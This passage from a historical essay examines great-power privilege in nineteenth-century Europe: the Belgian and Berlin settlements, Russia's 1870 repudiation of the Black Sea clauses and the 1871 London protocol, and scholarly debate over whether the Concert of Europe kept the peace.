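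William's first refusal, helped by a short war, won him a larger share of Limburg and Luxembourg and a fixed Belgian payment between July and October 1831. His second refusal was a costly mistake. He lost the citadel of Antwerp and ended up with the borders he could have had in 1831, but with an annual Belgian payment 3.4 million florins smaller. He also never received the payments for 1832 to 1838, which would have come to nearly 59 million florins at the original rate.

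The five powers guaranteed the settlement, including Belgium's neutrality. Mowat quotes the Earl of Clarendon, a former British foreign secretary, who said in 1867 that the guarantors were bound "not collectively but severally and individually". Under this reading, no guarantor could use the others' inaction as an excuse for its own.

### Russia submits its treaty to the powers

Russia defeated the Ottoman Empire in the war of 1877–78 and, without the other great powers, dictated peace at San Stefano on 3 March 1878. The treaty created a Bulgaria that stretched from the Danube to the Aegean. Britain and Austria-Hungary expected the new state to become a Russian dependency, so they insisted that Russia put the terms before a congress, which met in Berlin.

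Besides their strategic argument, they had a legal one that two signatories could not rewrite the Ottoman Empire's position between themselves, because the powers had regulated it jointly in treaties of 1856 and 1871. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, opened the congress in June on this basis and invited the powers to discuss the Treaty of San Stefano freely. The Russian delegate, Count Shuvalov, later conceded that the treaty was only preliminary and bound no one except Russia and the sultan.

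Wikisource's *The European Concert in the Eastern Question*, a commentary on the treaties, identifies what the 1878 congress replaced and covers the articles on Bulgaria, Serbia, Montenegro, Romania, Bosnia, Crete, Armenia and the Danube, among others. It treats the settlements of 1856 and 1878 as statements of one principle, that the powers could decide the future of Ottoman lands only jointly.

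The principle did restrain a victorious army, but much of the bargaining took place outside the congress. As at Vienna in 1814, a few governments had settled important points before the others sat down. Britain and Russia had secretly agreed to reduce Bulgaria's size. Britain had also signed a defensive alliance with the sultan on 4 June, nine days before the congress opened, and obtained the right to occupy Cyprus in return.

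The powers also disagreed about what a collective treaty required of them. At the Congress of Berlin, Lord Salisbury declared that Britain's promise to keep warships out of the Turkish Straits was owed to the sultan alone. Shuvalov, for Russia, replied that the closure of the Straits was a European principle and bound each signatory towards all the others. Russia had been made to accept Europe's authority over the Treaty of San Stefano, and was now invoking that authority against Britain. Both declarations are available on Wikisource.

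Bulgaria had no delegate at the Congress of Berlin. The treaty signed there on 13 July divided the Bulgaria of San Stefano into three parts. The north became a self-governing principality that paid tribute to the sultan. South of the Balkan mountains, the powers created the province of Eastern Rumelia, which had its own administration but remained under the sultan's political and military authority. Macedonia returned to direct Ottoman rule.

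### Recognition on conditions

Six great powers and the Ottoman Empire had seats at the Congress of Berlin. Greek delegates presented their country's claims to the congress at the end of June, and Romanian delegates presented theirs on 1 July. Neither delegation stayed for the decision. Serbia and Montenegro also sent envoys, but they had to lobby outside the meetings. The Dutch had been in much the same position in London after their ambassador lost his seat, although the Balkan governments had never held even a nominal seat.

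Romania had the strongest grievance. It had fought beside Russia in 1877, after Russia promised in writing to respect its territory. Russia now wanted back southern Bessarabia, which it had lost in 1856 and which had since passed to Romania, and Article 45 granted Russia the land. In exchange, Romania received the Danube delta and northern Dobruja from the Ottoman Empire. The congress also ordered the fortresses along the Danube demolished, but gave Romania a seat on the international commission that managed the lower river.

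Article 43 of the Treaty of Berlin recognised Romania's independence on condition that it surrender Bessarabia and, under Article 44, that it not use religion to bar anyone from civil and political rights, public employment or any profession. The second condition mattered most to Romania's Jews, since the constitution of 1866 allowed only Christians to become naturalised citizens. The treaty imposed similar rules on Bulgaria, Serbia and Montenegro, and the sultan made a general promise of religious freedom in Article 62.

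The great powers accepted no such duty themselves. Russia confined most of its own Jews to its western provinces, and the treaty did not oblige it to stop. This is the kind of privilege, described earlier, in which the powers imposed a rule on others but were exempt from it.

Romania complied formally in 1879 by removing the religious test from its constitution, but it required most Jewish applicants to obtain citizenship one at a time, each by a separate act of parliament. It naturalised several hundred Jewish veterans of the recent war as a group, and very few other Jews before the First World War. Britain, France and Germany knew how limited the reform was, but they recognised Romania in February 1880. Bismarck cared at least as much about compensation for German investors in Romanian railways as about the reform. By granting recognition, the three powers gave up their main means of putting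 pressure on Romania.

### The fleet off Dulcigno

The powers used more force over Dulcigno, now Ulcinj, a small port on the Adriatic. The Treaty of Berlin gave Montenegro the districts of Plav and Gusinje, but the Albanians who lived there took up arms to prevent the transfer. After another exchange of territory failed, the powers decided in 1880 that Montenegro should have Dulcigno instead. Montenegrin troops had captured the port during the war, and the treaty had required Montenegro to return it.

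The Ottoman government delayed. In September all six great powers sent warships to the coast under a British admiral, but several of the powers did not intend to fire. Britain's prime minister, William Gladstone, then proposed seizing the customs revenue of Smyrna, a major Ottoman port. Russia and Italy were willing, while Austria-Hungary, France and Germany were not. The sultan gave way in October, before he had learned how divided the powers were. Ottoman troops drove out the Albanian defenders and handed over the town in late November.

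At Dulcigno, a joint threat worked even though half of the governments behind it would not have carried it out. The Albanians lost most, and no one had consulted them about either the original award or its replacement.

The powers also pressed the sultan to make concessions to Greece, which the treaty had only recommended, and he ceded Thessaly in 1881. Elsewhere, local resistance or the powers' own ambitions overturned parts of the settlement. Eastern Rumelia united with Bulgaria in 1885, and the following year the powers kept up the appearance of separation by agreeing that the prince of Bulgaria should also be governor of Eastern Rumelia. Austria-Hungary, which had received only the right to occupy and administer Bosnia, annexed it in 1908.

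### Weighing the results against the method

The case for the great powers' role at the London conference is fairly strong. French and Prussian troops stood near the same border in 1830, and the conference gave both governments a way to hold back without losing face. Other things helped, especially the Polish revolt, which kept Russia busy for most of 1831. *The Revolutions That Consolidated Empire* borrows the historian Matthew Rendall's phrase, a "qualified success for collective security", which seems about right. Belgium could not have survived alone after its defeat in August 1831, and without British opposition it might have lost territory to the French army that rescued it.

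The interests of Belgium's neighbours explain most of the settlement. Palmerston supported an independent Belgium because he wanted a state that France could not use against Britain. The inhabitants of eastern Limburg and Luxembourg had no vote on the treaty that transferred them from Belgium to the Dutch king, and the London conference never treated their wishes as decisive.

*The Revolutions That Consolidated Empire* argues that the London settlement also did harm outside Europe. The settlement kept the Dutch colonies intact, which, the paper argues, left William free to make up for the loss of Belgium by exploiting Java more harshly, through forced labour and compulsory export crops. The claim of direct cause goes too far, because his governor-general had arrived in Java to introduce this system months before the Belgian revolt. But the loss of Belgian taxes and industry did make colonial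 revenue more important to him.

The Berlin settlement is harder to defend, although it averted a likely war between Russia and Britain, perhaps involving Austria-Hungary. It also gave religious minorities a treaty that they and their supporters abroad could cite, which was new for most of them. But Romania, Serbia, Montenegro and Bulgaria did not sign the treaty that set out their duties to these minorities, and only the great powers could enforce it. They did so when enough of them cared about the outcome and enforcement required little of them.

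Article 61 was the clearest failure. The sultan promised reforms to protect his Armenian subjects, and the powers agreed to supervise the reforms. When massacres killed many tens of thousands of Armenians between 1894 and 1896, the powers protested and drew up a reform plan. But they could not agree to use force, although they had sent a joint fleet in 1880 to secure one small port for Montenegro.

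## Russia's release from the Black Sea clauses, 1870–71

Most of the states that the great powers restricted in the nineteenth century were small, but Russia was an exception. It lost the Crimean War to Britain, France, the Ottoman Empire and Sardinia, and the peace treaty of 30 March 1856 barred it from keeping a battle fleet off its own Black Sea coast. Russia declared itself free of this restriction in October 1870. Before the other parties released it in March 1871, they had it sign a declaration that no state could free itself from a treaty unilaterally.

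### What Russia had promised

The Treaty of Paris of 1856 neutralised the Black Sea. Article XI opened its waters and ports to the merchant ships of every nation and closed them "formally and in perpetuity" to warships, including those of the coastal states. In Article XIII, Russia and the sultan promised not to keep naval arsenals on the coast. A separate convention let them keep a few light vessels on the sea, and under Article XIV it could be changed only with the consent of all the signatories.

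The convention, which the Spectator printed in May 1856, allowed each side six steamers of up to 800 tons and four smaller vessels of up to 200 tons, or 5,600 tons in all. HMS Warrior, a British ironclad launched four years later, was bigger than that whole squadron. At the peace congress, Britain raised the question of the shipyards at Nikolaev, which lay inland on a river. The Russian delegate, Count Orlov, answered that Russia could not with dignity extend a rule about the coast to the interior of the empire. But he promised that Russia would build no warships there for the Black Sea beyond those the treaty allowed.

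The clauses bound the sultan on the same terms but restricted him much less. He could keep as many warships as he liked in the Turkish Straits and the Aegean and bring them into the Black Sea if war broke out. Russia's main fleet was in the Baltic, and an older rule closed the Straits to foreign warships whenever the sultan was at peace.

*Treaty of London (1871)* quotes the historian M. S. Anderson, who called the restriction "extremely harsh and unprecedented" and saw nothing like it until the limits on Germany in 1919. Britain had, however, made France demolish the harbour and fortifications of Dunkirk under the peace of 1713, a partial precedent that concerned one port rather than a whole coast. Some British politicians also had doubts about the restriction. Earl Russell, who had represented Britain in peace talks at Vienna in 1855, recalled in a letter printed in *The End of the Crimean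 System* (Mosse, 1961) that he had thought the terms "too degrading to a Power like Russia".

### The timing

Kovačević (2018), in *Politics of Russia in Europe 1870-1875*, describes cancelling these clauses as the single purpose of Russian foreign policy after 1856. Prince Gorchakov, the foreign minister, first proposed a unilateral declaration in November 1866. The ministers of war and finance objected that the army, the fleet and the treasury were not ready for the possible consequences, and Tsar Alexander II gave way.

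Gorchakov then needed a partner. France would not discuss the subject, but Prussia would. In an oral agreement of 1868, Russia agreed to stay neutral if Prussia fought France and to send 100,000 men to the Austrian border to keep Austria-Hungary out. In return, Prussia promised to support Russia over the Black Sea clauses.

War between France and Prussia began in July 1870. The Prussians captured Napoleon III at Sedan on 2 September, and the French army besieged in Metz surrendered on 27 October. The Russian council of ministers met the same day. France, one of the guarantors of the 1856 treaty, could no longer enforce it, and Gorchakov expected no more than a "war on paper" from the other guarantors. The ministers kept the claim narrow, leaving out the land in Bessarabia that Russia had lost in 1856 and the ban on fortifying the Åland Islands in the Baltic. According to Mosse's source, a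 participant in the meeting, some of the ministers wondered as they left whether they had decided too lightly.

The Prussian chancellor, Bismarck, had suggested that Russia quietly build the ships and wait for someone to complain. Gorchakov refused because he wanted the other powers to acknowledge Russia's right to build them. Distefano (2004), in *Le Protocole de Londres du 17 janvier 1871*, the fullest legal study of the episode, quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's remark that the Russians wanted recognition of a right to keep warships there, "not actually to have them". The fleet figures support Taylor, since Russia had hardly more naval strength in the Black Sea when it next fought the Ottoman Empire, in 1877, than in 1871. Only the other signatories could give Russia the recognition it wanted, so they had something to bargain with even though none of them was willing to fight.

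### Gorchakov's circular of 31 October 1870

Gorchakov addressed his circular to the Russian ambassadors in the signatories' capitals. He began with Russia's security, in a passage The Times published in English that November in *The Treaty of 1856*. Russia had disarmed in the Black Sea, he wrote, while the Ottomans could still keep an unlimited navy in the Straits and the Aegean, and Britain and France could gather squadrons in the Mediterranean. The Straits were closed to foreign warships only in peacetime, so enemy ships could reach the Russian coast in wartime, when Russia would most need a fleet. Ironclads, which nobody had foreseen in 1856, had made the disparity worse.

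He also complained of breaches by others. The settlement of 1856 and later agreements had kept Moldavia and Wallachia, the core of the future Romania, as two principalities under the sultan. They had since united under one ruler and brought in a foreign prince, and the powers had allowed this over Russia's objections. The sultan had also let foreign warships through the Straits.

Gorchakov concluded from these facts that, because others had broken several essential clauses of the treaty, the tsar could not accept that the clauses affecting Russia's own interests still bound him. The tsar therefore withdrew from the Black Sea restrictions and from the naval convention with the sultan, but said that he would keep the rest of the treaty.

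The argument from breach had support from Emer de Vattel, the eighteenth-century jurist whose handbook foreign ministries still consulted. He had written that if one party broke a peace treaty, the injured party could treat the whole treaty as ended or release itself from the corresponding promise. But the union of the two principalities did not make Russia's coast any less safe. It had reduced the sultan's authority, and he had accepted it in 1866. Britain had also rejected similar reasoning in 1864, when Austria and Prussia cited a Danish breach of an 1852 treaty as grounds for abandoning it. Britain held that one party's breach did not release a state from its obligations to all the others.

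The points about ironclads and the balance of forces belonged to a different doctrine, *rebus sic stantibus* ("things standing thus"), which holds that a treaty depends on the circumstances that were essential to it when the parties made it. Some nineteenth-century writers thought that a treaty lapsed when those circumstances changed, and Gorchakov was relying on this view. A more cautious view was that the change entitled a state to ask for revision, but the treaty stayed in force until the other parties agreed.

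### Granville objects to the method

Lord Granville, the British foreign secretary, replied on 10 November. He argued that only the parties together could release a state from the clauses, and hardly discussed whether the clauses were fair. Gorchakov had made Russia the sole judge of its own complaint. If every signatory could do the same, Granville wrote, treaties would fall under "the discretionary control of each one of the Powers" that had signed them. He added that Britain would have examined a Russian request in a friendly spirit.

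The main ideas came from the prime minister, Gladstone, who had criticised neutralization in Parliament as early as May 1856. An argument about Russia's method suited a government that did not much believe in the clauses and had no ally to help enforce them. The argument was also serious, because the other side cannot rely on a promise that the promisor can cancel at will.

Gorchakov dismissed the note as a dissertation on international law. According to Mosse, Gorchakov gave the British ambassador two better answers. The first was that Britain would never have made concessions in response to a diplomatic request but was too prudent to fight over an accomplished fact. The second was that Britain had accepted without protest the changes of 1866, when Prussia abolished the German Confederation and the kingdom of Hanover.

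The other signatories objected to the procedure more than to the claim. Count Beust, the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, warned that Gorchakov's principle endangered all existing and future treaties. In December he conceded that no treaty could last for ever, but said that a state wanting a change had to ask the other signatories. The Ottoman grand vizier, Aali Pasha, rejected the declaration but reacted so calmly that he undercut the British protest. He later told the British ambassador how grateful he was that Britain had not pushed matters to a break with Russia.

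The possibility of war gave Britain some leverage. Its envoy at Prussian headquarters, Odo Russell, told Bismarck that Britain would have to fight Russia, with or without allies, if the matter stayed as it was. Gladstone was appalled when he found out and wrote that the statement "had not the slightest foundation". Granville, however, attributed Britain's whole success to the belief that it would fight, although he had admitted to Gladstone a few weeks before that Dover Castle could not resist a single ironclad.

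### The conference in London

Bismarck had asked Gorchakov to wait until Prussia had finished with France, but Gorchakov had refused. A war between Britain and Russia might now have given France an ally, so Bismarck proposed a conference of the signatories. He delayed the offer, hoping Britain would give him something in return over the French war, but Odo Russell ignored his hints. The powers chose to meet in London, partly because a French delegate could hardly go to Berlin.

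Britain agreed to a conference on condition that nobody settled the result in advance, but this was largely a formality. In late November Russia told Britain that it maintained its declaration "in principle", and Otway, a junior Foreign Office minister, gave this as his reason for resigning. On 5 December the Russian ambassador, Baron Brunnow, showed Granville a draft of his opening statement and readily accepted Granville's changes. Brunnow said he understood that the outcome had to satisfy public opinion in Britain as well as in Russia.

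The conference opened on 17 January 1871, and the delegates first signed a protocol on the legal question. They recognised it as "an essential principle of the law of nations" that no power can free itself from a treaty, or change its terms, without the consent of the other parties by friendly agreement. Austria-Hungary had proposed a stricter text, which would have obliged a state to ask the other parties before it acted. Russia had not asked, so that wording would have condemned its conduct much more plainly. The signed version required consent but did not specify when it had to be given, which later proved important.

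Discussion of the clauses themselves began on 24 January. Brunnow said that "in perpetuity" had been an unfortunate choice of words, since nobody could forbid the action of time. He no longer complained of breaches by others, and Distefano suggests two reasons for the change. The foreign prince in Romania belonged to the same Hohenzollern family as the king of Prussia, Russia's main supporter, and an argument from changed circumstances suited a request for revision better than an accusation did. The Ottoman delegate replied that a treaty of 1856 was too recent for time to have weakened it, but then said that his instructions allowed him to negotiate in return for guarantees and compensation.

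The compensation concerned the Straits. Under the treaty of 13 March 1871, which Mowat prints, the parties cancelled Articles XI, XIII and XIV and the naval convention. They kept the Straits closed in peacetime but allowed the sultan to open them to the warships of "friendly and allied Powers" if he thought this necessary to secure the rest of the 1856 settlement. Russia could now have a fleet in the Black Sea, but the sultan could also admit a British fleet before a war began. Kovačević judges that this left Russia in a weaker defensive position than the Straits convention of 1841 had. The British cabinet had mostly wanted to give the sultan unlimited control of the passage. The British ambassador in Constantinople proposed the narrower formula, and Gladstone supported it.

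Granville described the terms to the House of Lords on the day of signature. According to Hansard, the powers also extended the life of the European commission on the Danube by 12 years. France did not sign the January protocol until that day. Its delegate, the Duc de Broglie, had missed every earlier session because of the war, and said that he himself would have seen no sufficient reason to change the clauses.

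The process took four and a half months. Russia never formally withdrew the circular, and the tsar rewarded Gorchakov with the title of Serene Highness.

### Did the rule survive?

Many lawyers have seen the protocol as a way to cover up a defeat. The French jurist Louis Renault called the conference a "diplomatic comedy". The British jurist John Westlake thought the protocol honoured the binding force of treaties only in words. The German diplomat and jurist Heinrich Geffcken thought that Russia had broken faith on frivolous pretexts and that the protocol did not repair the damage.

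On the other side, W. E. Hall, who wrote a standard English treatise, conceded that Russia received "as the reward of submission to law" what it had tried to take, but he considered that a matter of politics. For a lawyer, it was enough that all the leading powers had signed a statement of the rule. Arnold McNair, later a judge of the International Court of Justice, counted the protocol among the fundamental declarations of international law. Distefano largely agrees with Hall and McNair. He argues that the treaty applied the principle stated in the protocol, and that Russia gave up its claim to judge its own case in exchange for the revision.

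The sceptics have the better case on the Black Sea itself. The other powers' consent meant little, because none of them was ready to expel Russian warships by force and refusal would have changed nothing. Brunnow's rehearsal with Granville also makes it hard to see the conference as a real examination of Russia's claim. But Russia did make concessions. It accepted new terms for the Straits that it did not like, confirmed the rest of the 1856 settlement, and signed a sentence that others could quote against it. How much that signature mattered depends on what happened the next time a strong state wanted to escape a treaty.

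### Batum, Bosnia and German rearmament

Russia itself was the next to try. In Article 59 of the Treaty of Berlin of 1878, the tsar had declared "his intention" to make Batum, a Black Sea port he had just acquired, a free port for commerce. In the summer of 1886 his successor announced the end of this status. The Russian government argued that circumstances had changed and that the tsar was free to withdraw a voluntary declaration. The wording of the article partly supported the second argument. Lord Rosebery, the British foreign secretary, answered that the declaration was part of a treaty, so the terms of the London protocol applied "in all their force". He left the other powers to decide how far they could acquiesce, and none joined the protest. As the Belgian lawyer Gustave Rolin-Jaequemyns observed, the only remedy would have been to retake Batum, which meant war with Russia, and nobody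 considered that. Russia ended the port's free status without a conference or a new treaty.

The rule had more effect in October 1908, when Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia, which it had occupied since 1878 but which still legally belonged to the sultan. In its note to the signatories, Austria-Hungary stressed the Ottoman Empire's recovery since 1878 and gave this as its reason for withdrawing its garrisons from the neighbouring district of Novi Pazar. The same recovery could have been a reason to return Bosnia, but Austria-Hungary justified the annexation by citing the province's progress under its administration and the need to settle its status before granting it a constitution.

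The Ottoman government replied that all the signatories had to agree to any departure from the treaty, and reminded Austria-Hungary that it had championed this principle in 1871. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, also cited the London conference and called for another European congress.

No congress met. Austria-Hungary sought consent only after the annexation, and from one government at a time. In February 1909 the Ottoman government accepted the annexation in return for 2.5 million Turkish pounds. Russia gave way in March, after Germany demanded a plain yes or no, and the remaining signatories agreed in an exchange of notes that April. The protocol's wording allowed this because it did not say that consent had to come first. Under the rule, Austria-Hungary therefore had to pay compensation and negotiate for six months, but the other signatories had no real chance to refuse.

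In March 1935 Germany reintroduced conscription, which the Treaty of Versailles forbade. Its government argued, much as Gorchakov had, that the other side had breached the treaty, since the victors had failed to disarm while Germany had kept its own obligations. France took the matter to the Council of the League of Nations. In April the Council adopted a resolution that repeated the sentence of 1871 almost word for word and condemned any unilateral repudiation of international obligations. This time no revised treaty followed, and the Council did not penalize Germany for what it had already done. In June Britain, which had voted for the resolution, agreed without France's consent to a German fleet far above the Versailles limits.

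These few cases suggest that the 1871 rule gave the other parties to a treaty leverage mainly over states that cared about their legal title. Russia in 1870 and Austria-Hungary in 1908 wanted other governments to recognise a legal right, and both gave something in return. Russia at Batum in 1886 and Germany in 1935 already had what they wanted and did not need anyone's agreement.

### What a small state could have expected

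Russia had several advantages in 1870 that were unrelated to the merits of its case. It was a full member of the conference that decided on its release, it had a powerful supporter in Prussia, and the other signatories could not coerce it without greater losses than they were willing to accept. Small states rarely had any of these advantages. For example, the Dutch king's earlier refusal of the Belgian terms had led to a blockade and a siege.

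Small states could sometimes escape a treaty if the powers were divided. Moldavia and Wallachia had done so by uniting, as Gorchakov complained, and Bulgaria did so by uniting with Eastern Rumelia in 1885. But they depended on the powers' tolerance and could not insist on a hearing. The London protocol required only the consent of the "contracting Powers", so it did not protect states that were subject to a treaty they had not signed. When Broglie praised the rule in 1871, he described it even more narrowly, as requiring the consent of "all the Great Powers". Serbia, the neighbour most alarmed by the annexation of Bosnia, was not a party to the Treaty of Berlin. On 31 March 1909, under threat of war, it had to declare that the annexation had not infringed its rights.

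Among small states, Montenegro came closest to Russia's position. Article 29 of the Treaty of Berlin barred it from having warships, closed its waters to the warships of all nations, and put Austria-Hungary in charge of policing its coast. Montenegro had not signed the treaty, so it could not demand a revision. The ban lasted 31 years, about twice as long as the Black Sea clauses had bound Russia. The powers lifted most of the restrictions in 1909 as part of the bargaining over Bosnia, on condition that Montenegro's main port, Antivari, remained commercial.

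## Whether great-power control kept the peace in the nineteenth century

The main defence of great-power privilege in the nineteenth century is that it prevented wars among the great powers. They did fight one another much less often after 1815 than before, but it is less clear that their special rights were the reason. The usual counts of war also leave out many of the people whom these powers conquered or policed.

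### Counting the wars

Slantchev (2005), in *Territory and Commitment*, cites the political scientist Kalevi Holsti, who counted 34 European conflicts between 1715 and 1814. Of these, 23 were over territory, and great powers fought one another 20 times. For the Concert era he found 13 wars, five of them involving territorial claims. Only one of the 13, the Crimean War of 1853–56, was between great powers.

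If the Concert era ran from 1815 to 1856, wars between great powers fell from one every five years in the earlier period to one in four decades. But European wars of all kinds fell only slightly, from about 3.4 per decade to 3.2.

Extending the count to July 1914 adds three more wars between European great powers: France against Austria in 1859, Prussia against Austria in 1866, and Prussia against France in 1870–71. Russia's war with Japan in 1904–05 is a fifth if Japan was a great power by then. The four European wars fell within eighteen years, with about 38 years of peace among the European great powers before them and 43 years after.

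The later peace weakens the case for giving the early Concert most of the credit. Bismarck maintained it until 1890 largely through alliances that denied France a partner, and it lasted another 24 years after he left office. Conferences helped in some crises, as at Berlin in 1878, but the great powers evidently could avoid fighting each other under arrangements quite different from the early Concert. The later peace also ended in a far worse war than the earlier one did.

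### Braumoeller's measurements

*Only the Dead* (2019), by Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, examines whether the frequency of conflict has changed since 1815. Braumoeller later explained his method in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

Braumoeller used records from the Correlates of War project, which counts a conflict between states as a war only if it causes at least 1,000 battle deaths. Such wars are too rare to show changes clearly, so he relied more on a larger set of smaller clashes. He included a clash only if one state used force and the other answered with force, because those cases could have grown into wars.

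He then divided the number of clashes by the number of opportunities, or pairs of states that could realistically have fought. For example, if 200 such pairs produced 10 clashes in one year and 800 pairs produced 20 in another, the number of clashes would double, but the rate would fall from 5 to 2.5 per hundred pairs. To find turning points, he used a computer program to compare the rates before and after many possible dates. The program also reshuffled the data thousands of times to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce.

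Without being given that date, the program found a break in the early 1850s, about when the Concert fell apart. Some versions of the test also showed a rise in the 1860s and a slight fall afterwards. According to Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), the median rate of conflict initiation quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, excluding the jumps during the world wars, and then fell by more than half.

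These results support the view that the Concert years were unusually peaceful, but they do not identify the cause. The revolutions of 1848 and the spread of railways came at nearly the same time as the break. Part of the long rise may also come from a change in coverage, because the project's data covered only some 20 states around 1816, almost all of them European, and later expanded to the rest of the world.

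Braumoeller attributed much of the variation to international orders, meaning security arrangements that include at least one major power and rest on principles it considers universal. He reports less conflict between states within an order than between states in different orders. According to Law & Liberty's summary of his finding, the Concert reduced conflict among its members but made them more willing to fight revolutionaries. Reiter's *Only the Dead and the Future of War* (2020) also calls the effects of such orders mixed.

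Even this relationship could run the other way, since governments may form orders in response to danger. Braumoeller acknowledged this possibility, and his research group later studied it with computer simulations. According to *Hierarchy and War* (2024), the field still lacks a convincing explanation for why changes in order affect conflict.

### Rival explanations

Several scholars attribute the peace to shared rules and restraint. The historian Paul Schroeder argued that statesmen learned from the Napoleonic Wars to respect one another's rights and to accept legal limits on what they could take. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave an explanation closer to ordinary self-interest. He argued that a long war against a would-be conqueror left the victors afraid of another war and unusually close to one another, and that their frequent meetings made cheating harder. Jennifer Mitzen's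 *Power in Concert* (2013) emphasises talk in shared forums, where governments made joint commitments that they felt pressure to honour.

British policy towards Greece in the 1820s shows both the practice and its limits. According to McMillan, George Canning, the foreign secretary, first hoped to mediate between the Greeks and the sultan. When he concluded that Russia would otherwise use force alone, he became willing to join Russia so that Britain could restrain it. Russia went to war with the Ottoman Empire in 1828 anyway. Britain and France then took their own measures against the sultan's side, including a French landing in southern Greece, to keep Russia from conducting the whole war alone.

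Slantchev doubts that anyone's preferences changed. He asks why, if statesmen had adopted new norms, they returned to war so quickly in the 1850s. He also thinks Jervis exaggerates the goodwill at the congresses, which were often bitter. He argues instead that the borders of 1815 gave the strongest states little reason to attack and the others good reason to expect resistance. Britain and Russia had obtained most of what they wanted in Europe. France and Prussia wanted more, but any large gain would have harmed states that were strong enough to stop them. Those states could credibly threaten to resist because they would have wanted to carry out the threat.

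If this is right, dissatisfied powers should have tested the threat from time to time and then backed down. France did so in 1840, when the other four powers opposed its Egyptian ally. It mobilised nearly half a million soldiers, but King Louis Philippe refused to fight and replaced his prime minister. In 1850 Prussia tried to organise a German union under its leadership, but gave way at Olmütz after Austria mobilised and sent an ultimatum.

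Exhaustion is a simpler explanation. After more than twenty years of war, governments had neither the money nor the will to fight another. This probably helped keep the peace in the first years, but France was ready to invade Spain by 1823. Slantchev adds that the great wars ending in 1648 and 1763 did not make governments give up force. Exhaustion also cannot explain why peace lasted longer after 1871 than after 1815, since the wars before 1871 had been much shorter.

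Others put more weight on British and Russian predominance. Schroeder himself held that Britain at sea and Russia on land were too strong for any coalition of the remaining powers to balance. Predominance explains why the other powers were cautious, but not why Britain and Russia were. Slantchev points out that the two could have used their strength to impose their will on Europe, and mostly did not.

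According to Kyle Lascurettes in a paper for RAND, realists, who explain international politics mainly by power and self-interest, argue that the Concert never existed or was little more than high-minded rhetoric. Lascurettes disagrees and favours an explanation of the Concert that combines institutions and shared identity. The London conference on Belgium counts against the realists' view and against the milder view that the Concert barely outlasted the 1820s.

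The explanations lead to different expectations about the wars of 1853–71.

| Explanation | Crimean War, 1853–56 | Wars of 1859–71 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared rules and restraint | Governments abandon consultation or stop honouring joint commitments | More wars follow because the rules have lost their hold |
| Self-interest in the 1815 borders | War starts over Ottoman lands, which the Vienna settlement left out | France and Prussia attack once Russia stops defending the settlement |
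| Exhaustion | War becomes possible when memories of 1815 fade | Further wars come until a new one exhausts the powers |
| British and Russian predominance | War comes when the two strongest powers quarrel | Other powers fight while Russia is weak and Britain stays out |
| No real Concert after the 1820s | Interests clash, as they could have earlier | More clashes follow, without any collapse of a system |

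### What the Crimean War changed

Two crises over the duchies of Schleswig and Holstein come close to testing whether great-power control kept the peace. In both, Denmark tried to bind Schleswig more tightly to itself, and Prussia intervened on the German side. In 1848 Russia, with British and French support, warned Prussia off, and Prussia accepted an armistice. In 1864 Russia stayed out, and Prussia and Austria took the duchies from Denmark by force.

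Slantchev attributes the difference to the Crimean War. Defeat weakened Russia, and the Black Sea clauses turned it against the settlement it once defended. France could then fight Austria in Italy in 1859, and Prussia could fight Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, without fearing that Russia would send an army against them. This explains the timing of the wars better than fading memories do.

The comparison is not quite as clear-cut as Slantchev suggests. Austria was busy with its own revolutions in 1848, but in 1864 it fought beside Prussia, making intervention much more dangerous for other states. Slantchev also concedes that the Concert might not have contained Prussia for much longer even without the Crimean War, because the Rhineland territory Prussia received in 1815 turned out to hold the coal that fuelled its industrialisation.

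The origins of the Crimean War are harder to explain with a theory based only on calculation. In Slantchev's account, Napoleon III set out to wreck the system by turning Britain and Russia against each other in the Near East. Braumoeller said in the 80,000 Hours interview that Russia, Britain and France stumbled into a war that none of them really wanted. Four powers met at Vienna in 1853 and drafted a compromise, which the sultan rejected. If Braumoeller is right, habits of consultation mattered less in the 1850s than Schroeder's or Mitzen's explanation suggests, because the powers were still consulting when peace failed.

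The powers' self-interest in the borders, backed by British and Russian strength, therefore best explains the pattern of peace and war. Shared procedures probably mattered more in particular disputes, where they gave governments a way to retreat or to watch a partner they distrusted. The powers' special rights let them change Belgium's status without a general war, but also allowed the victors of 1856 to impose terms that made Russia an opponent of the settlement.

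### Who is missing from the count

A count of wars between great powers records peace in a country that one great power occupies without objection from the others. Poland remained partitioned after 1815. Russian armies defeated Polish uprisings against Russian rule that began in 1830 and 1863, but these were not wars between states because there was no independent Polish state. In 1846 Austria annexed Kraków, the one Polish city that the treaties of 1815 had left nominally free. Prussia and Russia agreed to the annexation, and Britain and France only protested.

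Years in which the great powers put down revolts also count as years of peace among them. After the interventions in Naples and Spain, Austria suppressed revolts in Modena, Parma and the Papal States in the 1830s. In 1849 a Russian army helped Austria defeat Hungary, which had declared independence. Repression was part of the Concert's success, since the eastern powers cooperated to keep monarchs on their thrones. Braumoeller called the Concert a "repressive institution" in the interview, but also described its first four decades as the most peaceful on record in Europe.

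Colonial conquest is the largest omission from the claim that great-power control kept the peace. France invaded Algeria in 1830, and Lord Stuart, the British ambassador in Paris, suggested that Britain might join the expedition. McMillan treats this as another attempt to restrain a rival by staying close to it. Stuart was worried about French power, and his suggestion offered the Algerians no protection.

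The Correlates of War project puts wars between a state and a colony or other non-state group in a separate dataset. Braumoeller estimates that India had more than 500 princely states before unification, but the project does not count Britain's wars against them as wars between states. It also leaves out civilian deaths, because records of battle deaths are more reliable.

When Braumoeller added these wars, and wars between non-state groups, to the wars between states, his program detected no turning point in two centuries. This is consistent with the historian Edward Ingram's argument that European governments moved their fighting elsewhere under the Vienna system, but it does not prove it. Nobody knows how many opportunities for colonial war there were, so the combined figures are counts and cannot be compared directly with the rates that showed a break in the 1850s. Britain and France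 had also been conquering territory overseas long before 1815. Still, the combined count does not support the idea that great-power management made the world as a whole more peaceful.

### Proposals for a new concert

Some people who want to prevent a war among today's major powers still see the Concert as a model. Richard Haass and Charles Kupchan, two American foreign policy scholars, proposed a new one in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021. Its members would be China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia and the United States. It would have a permanent headquarters and staff, but members would talk until they agreed instead of voting, and formal decisions would stay with the United Nations and other existing bodies. Members would oppose changing borders by force and would tolerate one another's political systems.

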